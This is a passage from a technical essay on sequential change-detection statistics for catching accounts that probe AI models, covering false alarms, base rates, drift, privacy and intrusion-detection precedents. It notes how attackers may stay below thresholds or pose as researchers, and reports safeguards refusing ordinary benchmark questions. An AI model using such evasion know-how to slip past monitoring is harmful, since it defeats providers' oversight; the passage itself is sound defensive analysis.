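The formula works for classifier flags too. With $p_0=0.01$, $H=100$ and $\alpha=1\%$, three flags in 20 queries bring $M_t$ to about 50, and a flag on the next query takes it to about 920, past the threshold of 100. A bet placed entirely on a rate of 10% would already have reached 198 at query 20, but it would steadily shrink against an attacker whose true rate is 3%. Singh proves more generally that, with a single fixed alternative, an attacker can choose a constant rate at which the expected number of excess violations grows in proportion to $H$. The mixture keeps the excess to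 roughly $\sqrt{H}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the attacker can see $M_t$.

Singh also ran both monitors against an attacker that knew the rule and saw the current value. Violations per 24-task run fell from 12.0 without monitoring to 4.7 with the single alternative and 3.8 with the mixture. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack. Some of the drop in violations comes from stopping early, because the agents under the mixture monitor carried out only about half their tasks.

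### Rarely this week, or probably never

If weeks are independent, a weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and that chance approaches 100% as the years go on. In Khilar's experiments with real chat logs, the weekly test raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the attack-free runs on the final test weeks. An anytime-valid test at the 1% level limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long it runs.

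CUSUM's guarantee about the average run before a false alarm is the weaker kind, and no detector can have both a finite average run and a limited chance of ever giving a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains that a finite average makes an alarm certain sooner or later. An average can also hide early alarms. For example, a detector that sounds immediately in half of all streams and after two million queries in the rest has an average run of one million.

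The stronger promise makes detection slower, especially after a long clean history. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below $\alpha$, the defender has to divide $\alpha$ among all the times at which a campaign might start, and later starting times get smaller shares. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the starting time. For example, the defender could give a start at query $k$ the share $1/(k(k+1))$, since these shares add up to 1. With $\alpha=1\%$ and the example classifier, a campaign that starts after 10,000 clean queries takes about 160 queries to detect, and one that starts after a million takes about 220. CUSUM with an average run of one million queries takes about 96 in both cases.

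Whether slower detection is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm automatically closes a customer's account, it is reasonable to want a rule that will probably never raise a false one. If it only queues the account for an analyst to review, occasional false alarms are tolerable and the faster rule is better.

### When the benign distribution is unknown too

So far the gambler has known the benign distribution. Vladimir Vovk's conformal test martingales remove that requirement by betting on ranks. Give each query a suspicion score $s_n$, and compute the share of scores so far that are lower:

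$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n:s_i<s_n\}+\lambda_n\,\#\{i\le n:s_i=s_n\}}{n}$$

The random number $\lambda_n$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the queries are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the values $p_n$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The gambler bets that they aren't evenly spread. For instance, a bet of $f(p)=2p$ multiplies the wealth by 1.8 when $p_n=0.9$ and by 0.4 when $p_n=0.2$. The bet is fair because $f$ averages 1 over the interval. During a campaign with high suspicion scores, the values bunch near 1 and the gambler's wealth grows.

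On benign traffic, however, this gambler steadily loses money. The logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.31 per query on average, so after 1,000 benign queries it stands near −307, and evidence from an attack must first make up that loss. Wald's test had the same weakness. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk and colleagues, 2021) notes that the plain version loses efficiency over long periods and proposes versions modelled on CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the plain version's detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the benign period, and that even the CUSUM version's delay can be far longer than the theoretical minimum.

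Starting a new gambler at every query fixes this. The gambler who starts at query $k$ gets a stake $w_k$, and the test adds up everyone's wealth. If the stakes sum to at most 1, Ville's inequality covers the whole group, and the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below $\alpha$. If every stake is 1, the guarantee is instead on the average run before a false alarm. In a simulation with a moderate shift in normally distributed data, the restarted version detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster than the plain one. With scores learned from the stream, its delay approaches the best possible for late changes, which is about $\ln T/D$ for a change after $T$ observations, or $\ln\gamma/D$ for an average run of $\gamma$.

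When the attack starts matters because ranks compare each query with all earlier queries, including those from the attack. If a campaign begins soon after monitoring starts, its queries can come to dominate that history and then look normal.

Shin and colleagues give the general recipe behind these constructions. They define an e-detector as a process $M_t\ge0$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_0[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}_0[\tau]$$

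for every stopping rule $\tau$ and every distribution the defender counts as benign, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under that distribution. If the alarm sounds at $M_t\ge1/\alpha$, then $M_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$ when it does, so the average run must be at least $1/\alpha$ too. The sum $R_t$ behind the Shiryaev-Roberts rule is one example. Others need no likelihood ratios, because any bet that is fair or unfavourable under every benign distribution will do.

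Their demonstration uses the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They treat the team's form as unchanged while its average score difference is at most −1 point, and assume only that no game ends with a difference above 80. The games don't have to be independent or follow one fixed distribution. The detector is set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, and it raises the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

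This flexibility has limits, because a bound on the average generally has to hold given everything that came before, and bursts of flags like the crime novelist's violate it. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) goes further by treating the case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. A defender can use such a detector to learn that something has changed, but not whether the change is an attack.

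### Drift

Distribution-free tests can still raise false alarms because of drift, which is change in benign traffic unrelated to an attack. A conformal test assumes that benign queries are equally likely to arrive in any order. A new school term or a popular new app breaks that assumption, so the test accumulates evidence of a change just as it would during a probing campaign.

Real traffic drifts a lot. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds significant shifts over time, between groups of users and between regions. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studies WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and finds that 39% of the conversations in the log's 4.8-million-conversation version open with the same 500 characters as at least a hundred others. The number of these templated conversations jumped after September 2024. One of the most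 common templates is a request for Midjourney image prompts. A jump like that could easily resemble a campaign to a monitor looking for coordinated accounts.

Khilar measured how changing traffic affected false alarms in an earlier part of the same log. Thresholds set on early weeks for a 1% false-alarm rate triggered alarms in 12% of later attack-free weeks. The later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and overall traffic had moved away from the fixed reference.

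A defender with little history might build artificial weeks of benign traffic by drawing accounts at random from the log. But random drawing separates accounts that act together, such as students with the same homework deadline or accounts running one company's script. The artificial weeks therefore vary less than real ones, which makes the threshold too low. In Khilar's simulation with strongly clustered benign users, this method produced false alarms in 31% of windows for a test for correlated accounts, and in every window for a test of the whole traffic. Drawing whole past windows instead reduced the rate to 0.6%.

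Khilar adapts the monitor to real traffic in two steps. The monitor first compares each account with the benign traffic of the preceding four weeks, so a topic that has been popular for a month counts as ordinary. It then computes the same statistic for whole past weeks, comparing each with the four weeks before it, and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those values for a 1% false-alarm rate. Because these values already include the usual month-to-month drift, the threshold allows for it.

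This worked well for small groups of accounts and poorly for larger ones. The next table shows the false alarm rate in later attack-free weeks when the intended rate was 5%.

| How the threshold was set | Windows of 100 accounts | Windows of 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| From whole recent weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| From whole recent weeks, each against its own recent reference | 3.4% | 28.7% |

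The choice of statistic matters as much as the procedure. With an intended false alarm rate of 1%, the MMD test on each week's full set of accounts gave false alarms 11.6% of the time, even with updated thresholds. Only one statistic in that comparison kept to the intended rate, at 0.7%. It divides how tightly a group's queries cluster at a coarse scale by how tightly they cluster at a fine scale. Most of the drift affects both measures, so it cancels out.

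A reference that is updated to follow ordinary drift will also follow a campaign that grows slowly enough. *WATCH* (2025) instead reweights the conformal ranks to allow for shifts in the data. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a detector signals a lasting change, the old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt for the new conditions.

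Anytime-valid tests are especially vulnerable to calibration error, because even a small persistent error compounds for as long as the test runs. They are also slow when the history is short. Khilar's version ranks each week against about 320 past benign windows. The most extreme rank adds at most 2.24 to the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, and an alarm at $\alpha=1\%$ needs 4.6, so even an obvious campaign takes at least three weeks to detect.

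Verifying that calibration has worked is also hard. One of Khilar's detectors gave no false alarms in 960 test windows, but the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share the same drift. If we count weeks instead of windows, the result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 12%. On 17 later weeks not used in the design, the same detector's rate was 1.9%, and Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the intended rate. Confirming a rate of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 attack-free weeks without a false alarm, which is almost six years, and the traffic would change during that time.

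## How many false alarms would a large service produce, and who would they hit?

Suppose a service has one million accounts that each send 100 queries a week, and the monitor runs a separate CUSUM on every account. As in the running example, the classifier flags 1% of benign queries and 10% of attack queries. If each CUSUM runs for an average of one million benign queries before a false alarm, the service's 100 million weekly queries would produce up to about 100 false alarms a week. Any one account would have about a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each week. If the monitor also catches 20 real campaigns that week, about one alarm in six is genuine.

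### The base-rate argument

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the general version of this point in 2000 about break-ins to computer networks. Write $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid\neg I)}$$

Axelsson imagines a small installation that logs one million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions, so $P(I)$, the probability that a record is part of an intrusion, is 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are genuine. Detecting only 70% of intrusions lowers that to 58%. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are genuine, even with perfect detection. Because benign records are so numerous, the share of alarms that are genuine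 depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

The example service also has the same base rate, 20 campaigns among a million accounts. Reviewing the classifier's flags one at a time would be impractical, because only about one in 5,000 comes from an attacker. Benign traffic produces about a million flags a week, while the 20 campaigns, at 96 queries each, together produce about 200.

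Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain far more misuse than real traffic does. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) avoid scores that depend on how common misuse is. They report the share of attacks a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of benign conversations. That allows a fair comparison of monitors, but if each account on the example service had one conversation a week, a 10% false-positive rate would flag 100,000 accounts each week. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) measured false-positive rates from 0% to 19% across 11 systems. The system with no false positives missed nearly all the undisguised harmful requests.

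### Why fewer false alarms cost so little

CUSUM can overcome the base-rate problem by requiring more evidence before raising an alarm. Increasing the average run between false alarms to 100 million queries cuts false alarms to about one a week, so about 95% of alarms are genuine. The detection delay increases only from 96 to about 128 queries.

This change raises the threshold from 13.8 to 18.4. A campaign's total rises steadily and covers the extra 4.6 in about 32 queries. A benign account's total can rise that far only by luck, and the chance that it does so before falling back to zero is roughly one in 100. Halme and Koivunen (2026) found the same pattern in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, which simulated small shifts in noisy data. Each tenfold increase in the average run added about 18 observations to the detection delay.

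### Honest users who look like attackers

This estimate is too optimistic because it uses the same 1% flag rate for every honest account. People who ask about dangerous subjects as part of their job will probably be flagged more often. With the example's weights, any account with a flag rate above about 4% will eventually set off an alarm, and at 5% this takes about a month of normal use.

The next table gives the average number of queries before a false alarm for honest users with different flag rates.

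| Honest user's flag rate | Threshold 13.8 | Threshold 18.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 million | 3 billion |
| 2% | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 3% | 4,700 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 410 | 590 |
| 8% | 140 | 190 |

The higher threshold makes false alarms 100 times rarer for a typical user, but it helps much less with the users who set off the most. Suppose 1% of the accounts, or 10,000, have a flag rate of 5%. They would set off about 2,400 false alarms a week at the lower threshold and about 1,700 at the higher one. With 20 real campaigns, roughly one alarm in 100 would be genuine at either threshold. The same users would set off false alarms again every month or so.

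Evaluation teams are one such group. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed about 8% of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's tasks, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Novelists can be mistaken for attackers because some attackers disguise harmful requests as work on fiction. One automated attack in the benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues rewrites a request for a cult indoctrination plan as a request for help with a novel. Doctors who ask about lethal doses and security researchers who look for software flaws can also be mistaken for attackers.

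Even an investigation may not show whether some scientists intend harm. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain of their intent. More queries of the same kind might not have resolved that uncertainty.

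The provider can also raise everyone's flag rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some probably benign requests as a safety margin. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is sensible for a filter, but it makes a CUSUM calibrated on the old flags raise more false alarms. If an update raised every honest user's flag rate from 1% to 2%, the example service would get about 1,000 false alarms a week at the lower threshold.

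### Separate baselines

One remedy is to compare each user with similar users. If security researchers normally have a flag rate of 5%, the monitor can use 5% as $f_0$ for them so that their totals stop drifting upwards.

But this makes attackers in the group much harder to detect. If a campaign still has a flag rate of 10%, each flag adds only 0.69 to the total instead of 2.30, and the relative entropy falls from 0.144 to 0.021 per query. Detection takes about 670 queries instead of 96, so an attacker gains a lot by posing as a researcher. The provider therefore has to verify who belongs to the group rather than rely on users to declare it themselves.

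Detectors are also hard to calibrate for small groups. A group of 500 accounts sends 50,000 queries a week, so collecting even one million benign queries takes 20 weeks, and traffic will drift in the meantime.

Giving each account its own baseline avoids having to define groups, but it may let an attacker teach the system that illegitimate activity is normal, which Axelsson lists among the weaknesses of self-learning intrusion detectors. Changing an account's baseline only after somebody has reviewed the account is safer, although a cleared account then becomes more valuable to steal or buy.

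### Controlling the share of false alarms

The average run limits how many false alarms occur in a week, but the share of alarms that are false also depends on how many campaigns there are. In a week with no campaigns, every alarm is false. The expected share is called the false discovery rate:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(1,R)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the number of accounts with an alarm so far, and $V$ is the number of those alarms that are false.

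If the defender knows how often campaigns start, Shiryaev's rule controls the false discovery rate directly. If the monitor raises an alarm once the probability of a campaign reaches 95%, that rate is at most 5%, however many accounts there are. Halme and Koivunen describe a proof that using the same threshold for every account is enough. At 20 new campaigns per 100 million queries, reaching 95% requires evidence that raises the odds of a campaign by a factor of about 95 million, which takes about 127 queries.

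Without that knowledge, a fixed limit on the false discovery rate conflicts with fast detection. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that any rule with a finite average run before a false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. The worst case occurs when a service has no campaigns and a report is written at the first alarm. Some methods keep the rate low indefinitely, but, like anytime-valid tests, they are slower to detect a campaign that starts late.

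Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Their "error over patience" is the false discovery rate at the time of a report divided by the expected time until that report. Keeping it below $\alpha$ in every case limits the false discovery rate to $\alpha B$ for any report that takes at most $B$ time steps on average.

One of their procedures keeps an e-detector for each account, such as the Shiryaev-Roberts sum $R_t$, and sorts the $K$ accounts from strongest evidence to weakest. It then finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at least

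$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and reports the top $k$ accounts. When several accounts have strong evidence, each one needs less.

For example, the service might accept a false discovery rate of 10% in a report that comes after 1,000 queries per account on average, so $\alpha=0.1/1000=0.0001$. With a million accounts, a lone campaign's detection statistic must reach $10^{10}$, which takes about 160 queries. If 20 campaigns appear together, the threshold falls to $5\times10^8$, which takes about 140 queries. Monitoring a million accounts is therefore practical if the benign model is right.

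The guarantee doesn't require accounts to be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid when the decision to stop uses information from all accounts. Drift in ordinary traffic can break that condition. It can also raise thousands of totals at once, and the procedure would then require less evidence just when the evidence was least reliable. The method also doesn't help the security researcher with a 5% flag rate, because the evidence against them grows without limit under the wrong baseline.

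### What a mistake costs

The right threshold depends on what the provider does after an alarm. Let $c$ be the harm of acting against an innocent user and $b$ the benefit of acting against an attacker. Acting makes sense when the probability of a campaign exceeds $c/(b+c)$. A probability of 10% is enough if the harm is a ninth of the benefit, but the provider should wait for 99% if the harm is 99 times the benefit. With the example's flag rates and base rate, it takes about 92 queries to reach 10% and about 139 to reach 99%, so a provider could start with a mild response and still impose a severe one fairly soon.

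Human review uses staff time, the limiting resource in many security centres and banks, and lets a stranger read the customer's conversations, though it seems the mildest response because the customer may never notice it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when attackers are rare, and that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise.

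Slowing an account down, or giving it a weaker model, limits what an attacker gains while evidence builds up. When the safeguards on Fable 5 block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. The company initially hid a similar restriction on using the model for AI research, but withdrew that policy after a backlash (Fortune, 2026). In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that attackers can probe visible safeguards, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and have very few false positives. But it called hiding the restriction "the wrong tradeoff". Honest users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about, and may blame the model for the poor answers.

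Identity checks let honest specialists get a more suitable baseline, but they take time. OpenAI offers verified security professionals less sensitive classifiers. Vaughan (2026), a developer's blog, describes reports of weeks-long waits and notes that each team member has to apply separately. In one reported case, false positives blocked the verification process. Providers also can't verify every fact about a user. When the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

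A ban does the most harm to an innocent customer, and it may not stop an attacker who has other accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 1,600 a week (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). In the previous half-year, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

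These figures don't give a false-alarm rate for detecting campaigns. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists grounds for a ban other than probing, such as opening an account from an unsupported location. There were fewer than four appeals per 100 bans, and nobody knows how many of the users who didn't appeal were innocent. Attackers with disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, and an honest user might switch to a competitor instead.

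### The privacy cost of keeping histories

CUSUM itself needs little personal data. The monitor can score a query, update one number for the account and delete the text. But a reviewer needs the text to judge whether an alarm is genuine, and detectors that compare new queries with earlier ones must store the earlier ones, at least in compressed form.

Starting in June 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

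Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode agreements that promised business customers nothing would be stored. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that Microsoft effectively restricted internal use of the model while its lawyers reviewed the terms, and that Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years. An honest user can therefore lose privacy because of a false alarm even if the provider takes no other action, and people with sensitive work again lose the most.

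Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor histories without reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the content on the customer's infrastructure or encrypts it with keys the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a similar option in which alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

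Under these arrangements the customer has to investigate the alarms. A bank with its own security team can probably do that well, and it knows which of its staff are researchers. But the provider can't check the conversation behind an alarm unless the customer shares it, and a customer who is running a campaign has no reason to share it. The alarms may also show such a customer which queries trigger them.

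## What do intrusion and fraud monitoring show?

Network security teams have used sequential tests for more than twenty years, and banks have scored card payments for fraud even longer. In both fields, as at AI companies, attacks are rare, honest users can look suspicious, and attackers adapt. Sequential tests have worked very well against attacks that can't avoid producing strong evidence, but detectors that look for anything unusual have a much weaker record.

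### Port scans

An attacker often has to find out which machines are on a network before breaking into it. In a port scan, the attacker tries to connect to many addresses to find one running a vulnerable service. Each attempt is an ordinary connection request, and the attacker learns from the reply.

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a detector based on the observation that scanners fail to connect far more often than honest visitors do. Honest visitors usually have the name of a working server, while scanners don't know which addresses are in use. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the two sites in the study, only about 4.4% of addresses were in use.

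The detector runs Wald's test on each outside address. It assumes that 80% of an honest visitor's connections succeed, but only 20% of a scanner's. A failure therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by $0.8/0.2=4$, and a success divides it by 4. The targets are to catch 99% of scanners and to flag at most 1% of honest visitors, which gives the two thresholds:

$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}=99\quad\text{(scanner)},\qquad\frac{0.01}{0.99}=\frac{1}{99}\quad\text{(honest)}$$

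Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64, and a fourth raises it to 256, past the upper threshold. Only the first attempt on each address counts, so a legitimate program that keeps retrying a dead server adds only one failure.

The relative entropy is 0.83 per attempt, nearly six times that of the example classifier with 1% and 10% flag rates. Wald's approximation predicts a decision after 5.4 attempts on average. The ratio moves in large steps and so overshoots the threshold, which raises the average to about 6.6. In practice, most scanners were detected after only about four attempts, because they failed almost every time rather than the assumed 80% of the time.

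The next table compares the test with two widely used intrusion detection systems on a day of traffic at Berkeley. It leaves out known worms and connections that the firewall blocked.

| Detector | Rule for an alarm | Scanners caught | Alarms that were right | Average addresses tried before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | Likelihood ratio reaches 99 | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 20 different addresses, counting only failures for common services | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
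| Snort | 5 different addresses within 60 seconds | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

Snort looks for scans within a time window, so it misses anyone who scans slowly, and Bro misses anyone who stops before reaching its high count threshold. Wald's test avoids both problems by weighing successful connections against failed ones, however long they take to arrive.

In the full Berkeley data, the test flagged 33 of the 2,811 honest hosts that contacted at least four addresses, or 1.2%, which is close to the intended limit. At the other site, the International Computer Science Institute, it flagged none of 96. Web crawlers and proxies caused 29 of the 33 false alarms. More observations would not have cleared these hosts, because crawlers do scan the site and proxies may pass on both honest and malicious traffic.

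The detection rates should be treated with some caution. Jung and colleagues did not know the intent of most of the outside hosts, so they classed many as suspects because more than 80% of the addresses those hosts tried had failed to connect. The detector also looks for a high failure rate, and the paper calls this argument nearly circular. Better evidence is that the new test caught all 129 scanners that Bro had already flagged at the two sites, after about four attempts each.

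Early detection helped in practice. Berkeley automatically blocked the scanners that Bro found, and staff reported that attackers usually compromised a machine within hours when the blocking failed, but took days or weeks when it worked. The better detector found nearly 14,000 malicious hosts in one day, where Bro had flagged 122 scanners, but the blocking system could not handle thousands of blocks a day.

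Like any version of Wald's test, the detector stops testing a host once it has cleared it, so it can miss an office computer that runs normally for months and is then infected by a worm. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) addresses this by resetting the likelihood ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is CUSUM without the logarithms. Because some worms had infected most of the internet's vulnerable machines within minutes, the paper also limits how quickly a machine can make new connections. This reduces the damage while evidence builds up, much like slowing down a suspicious account.

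### Connection floods

A flood attack is an attempt to make a server unavailable. An internet connection normally begins with a packet called a SYN and ends with one called a FIN. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends SYN packets with forged return addresses and never completes the connections. The server holds a place in its queue for each incomplete connection, typically for up to 75 seconds, so the queue fills up and legitimate users can't connect.

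A monitor that counted only opening packets would mistake a busy hour for an attack. In 2002 Wang, Zhang and Shin, in *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, avoided this by comparing openings with closings, which stay close together whether traffic is heavy or light. Every 20 seconds, their monitor divides the difference between the two by the recent average number of closings. Calling the result $X_n$, it then updates a CUSUM:

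$$y_n=\max(0,\;y_{n-1}+X_n-a)$$

The allowance $a$ keeps the total near zero in normal traffic. The monitor doesn't need a detailed description of either kind of traffic, and most drift cancels, as it does in Khilar's ratio of coarse to fine clustering.

The researchers added simulated floods to traffic from the University of North Carolina. At a router near the victim, the monitor took no more than one 20-second period to detect a flood of 500 opening packets per second, which is about the minimum rate needed to disable an unprotected server. Detection near the attacker is harder, because each network may carry only part of the flood. A monitor there took about 36 seconds to detect 80 packets per second and almost six minutes to detect 35. At 33 packets per second, it missed 30% of the floods.

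An attacker who needs 14,000 packets per second to defeat a specialised firewall could therefore spread them over 400 similar networks and stay near the detection limit in each. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical because the attacker would need access to so many networks. Their monitor raised no false alarms on attack-free traffic from three organisations, but the recordings covered only a few hours.

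Tartakovsky, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2012), in *Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods*, tested two detection rules on a real flood attack against a chat server at the University of Michigan. They counted attempted connections in each 20-millisecond interval. The attack raised the average count from about 1,669 to 1,888 and nearly doubled the standard deviation. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule detected it after 7 counts (roughly 0.14 seconds) and CUSUM after about 10 (roughly 0.21 seconds). One attack is too few to rank the two rules, although the theory for repeated false alarms favours Shiryaev-Roberts.

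The researchers set both thresholds to give two false alarms per 1,000 counts, but saw about seven. At 50 counts a second, that would be about 30,000 false alarms a day. Bursts in the real traffic may explain the difference, because they had chosen the thresholds using counts drawn independently from normal traffic.

Detection was also slower than the formula predicts. If the counts followed normal distributions with the measured averages and spreads, the relative entropy would be about 2.5 per count. With CUSUM's threshold of 6.68, the formula then gives a delay of about three counts, whereas the actual delay was ten. Seven extra counts hardly matter here, but the same proportional slowdown would increase the example classifier's delay from 96 queries to about 300.

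Tartakovsky and colleagues expected many false alarms. They propose using the low-compute detector to trigger a slower one, which would analyse the frequency spectrum of the traffic and confirm or dismiss each alarm. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues use a similar two-stage design for chat models.

### Why these attacks were easy to catch

Scanning and flooding leave evidence that attackers can't remove by changing the timing or order of their packets. A scanner who doesn't know which machines exist has to try addresses that don't respond, and a flooder has to leave connections open to fill a server's queue. A failed connection also means much the same everywhere, so Jung and colleagues could use identical settings at both sites without training the detector.

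Sequential tests detect network scanners quickly because honest visitors' connection attempts rarely fail. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot agree that scanners still have to search, but point out that machines and services now come and go much more. If honest visitors succeeded only 60% of the time instead of 80%, the average detection time would rise from 5.4 attempts to about 13, by Wald's approximation.

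### Learned detectors in practice

Sommer and Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so few learned anomaly detectors for networks were in operational use when researchers had published so many. They argued mainly that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen, whereas an anomaly detector has to find new attacks after learning only what normal traffic looks like.

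Sommer and Paxson add several practical difficulties. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual events happen all the time, and an analyst can't tell from an alarm about an unusual event whether it is harmful. Mistakes also do more harm than in product recommendation, where customers can ignore a bad suggestion. Good public data for testing detectors is scarce. Without rejecting machine learning, Sommer and Paxson advise researchers to choose a narrow target and to understand why their measurements should reveal it. The port-scan detector fits this advice well.

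Their argument was based on experience, so later evidence from security operations centres, the teams that investigate an organisation's alerts, is a useful check. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate for a single centre.

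The interviews suggest that most of these alarms are "benign triggers", where a tool correctly detects the pattern it was built to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture, which the analyst took to be a fold-down table, with "drop table" in its name. Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The centre couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words.

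Knowing what the customer sells would solve this problem, but raising the threshold wouldn't. This kind of knowledge can be hard to get even inside one organisation. An analyst described a team investigating a surge of strange traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool. The networking staff at the next desks hadn't known about the tool either. An AI provider with a million customers will usually know far less about each of them than an organisation knows about itself.

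In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts collected over four years at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The team's tools raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and 0.01% came from successful attacks.

Even 0.01% is about 11,500 alerts, and the centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in that period, so a single attack can set off many alerts. But they may come too late. In one case, an intruder made a few failed connections, found a misconfigured database, and downloaded files to the server two minutes after connecting. Of the roughly 1,100 alerts this produced, only one concerned the intruder's own address, and the rest concerned what the compromised server did afterwards. A test that needs four more failures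 than successes would have had little evidence to use. Four of the 11 attacks could not be detected from the network alerts.

These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network. Later work still relies on such limited evidence. For example, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a 0.01% figure from a single organisation to support its claim that the rarity of real attacks is a main cause of alert fatigue.

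Machine learning has worked better for sorting alerts that other tools have already raised. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that systems that learn from analysts' past decisions have reduced workloads while missing few attacks. This fits Sommer and Paxson's argument, since these systems learn from labelled examples of familiar alerts. But *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) points out that filtering alerts afterwards does not fix the badly written rules that produce so many of them.

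Such systems also depend on the quality of the decisions they learn from. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely justify their judgements correctly. The study is small, but it raises a problem for any provider that has to explain a ban to a customer.

### Card testing

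Fraud monitoring offers an even closer parallel to probing an AI model. In card testing, criminals with a list of stolen card numbers make small payments through an online shop to find out which cards still work, and keep the numbers that the bank approves. Some also guess missing details, such as the expiry date or security code, by trying one combination after another, which payment companies call an enumeration attack.

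A criminal using enumeration to find valid payment card details, like someone probing a model, can only send requests and study the answers. If a refusal includes a reason, such as "expired card", it helps the criminal choose what to try next. Most attempts fail, but a single success can be valuable elsewhere. In 2024 Visa estimated that enumeration led to about $1.1 billion in fraud a year.

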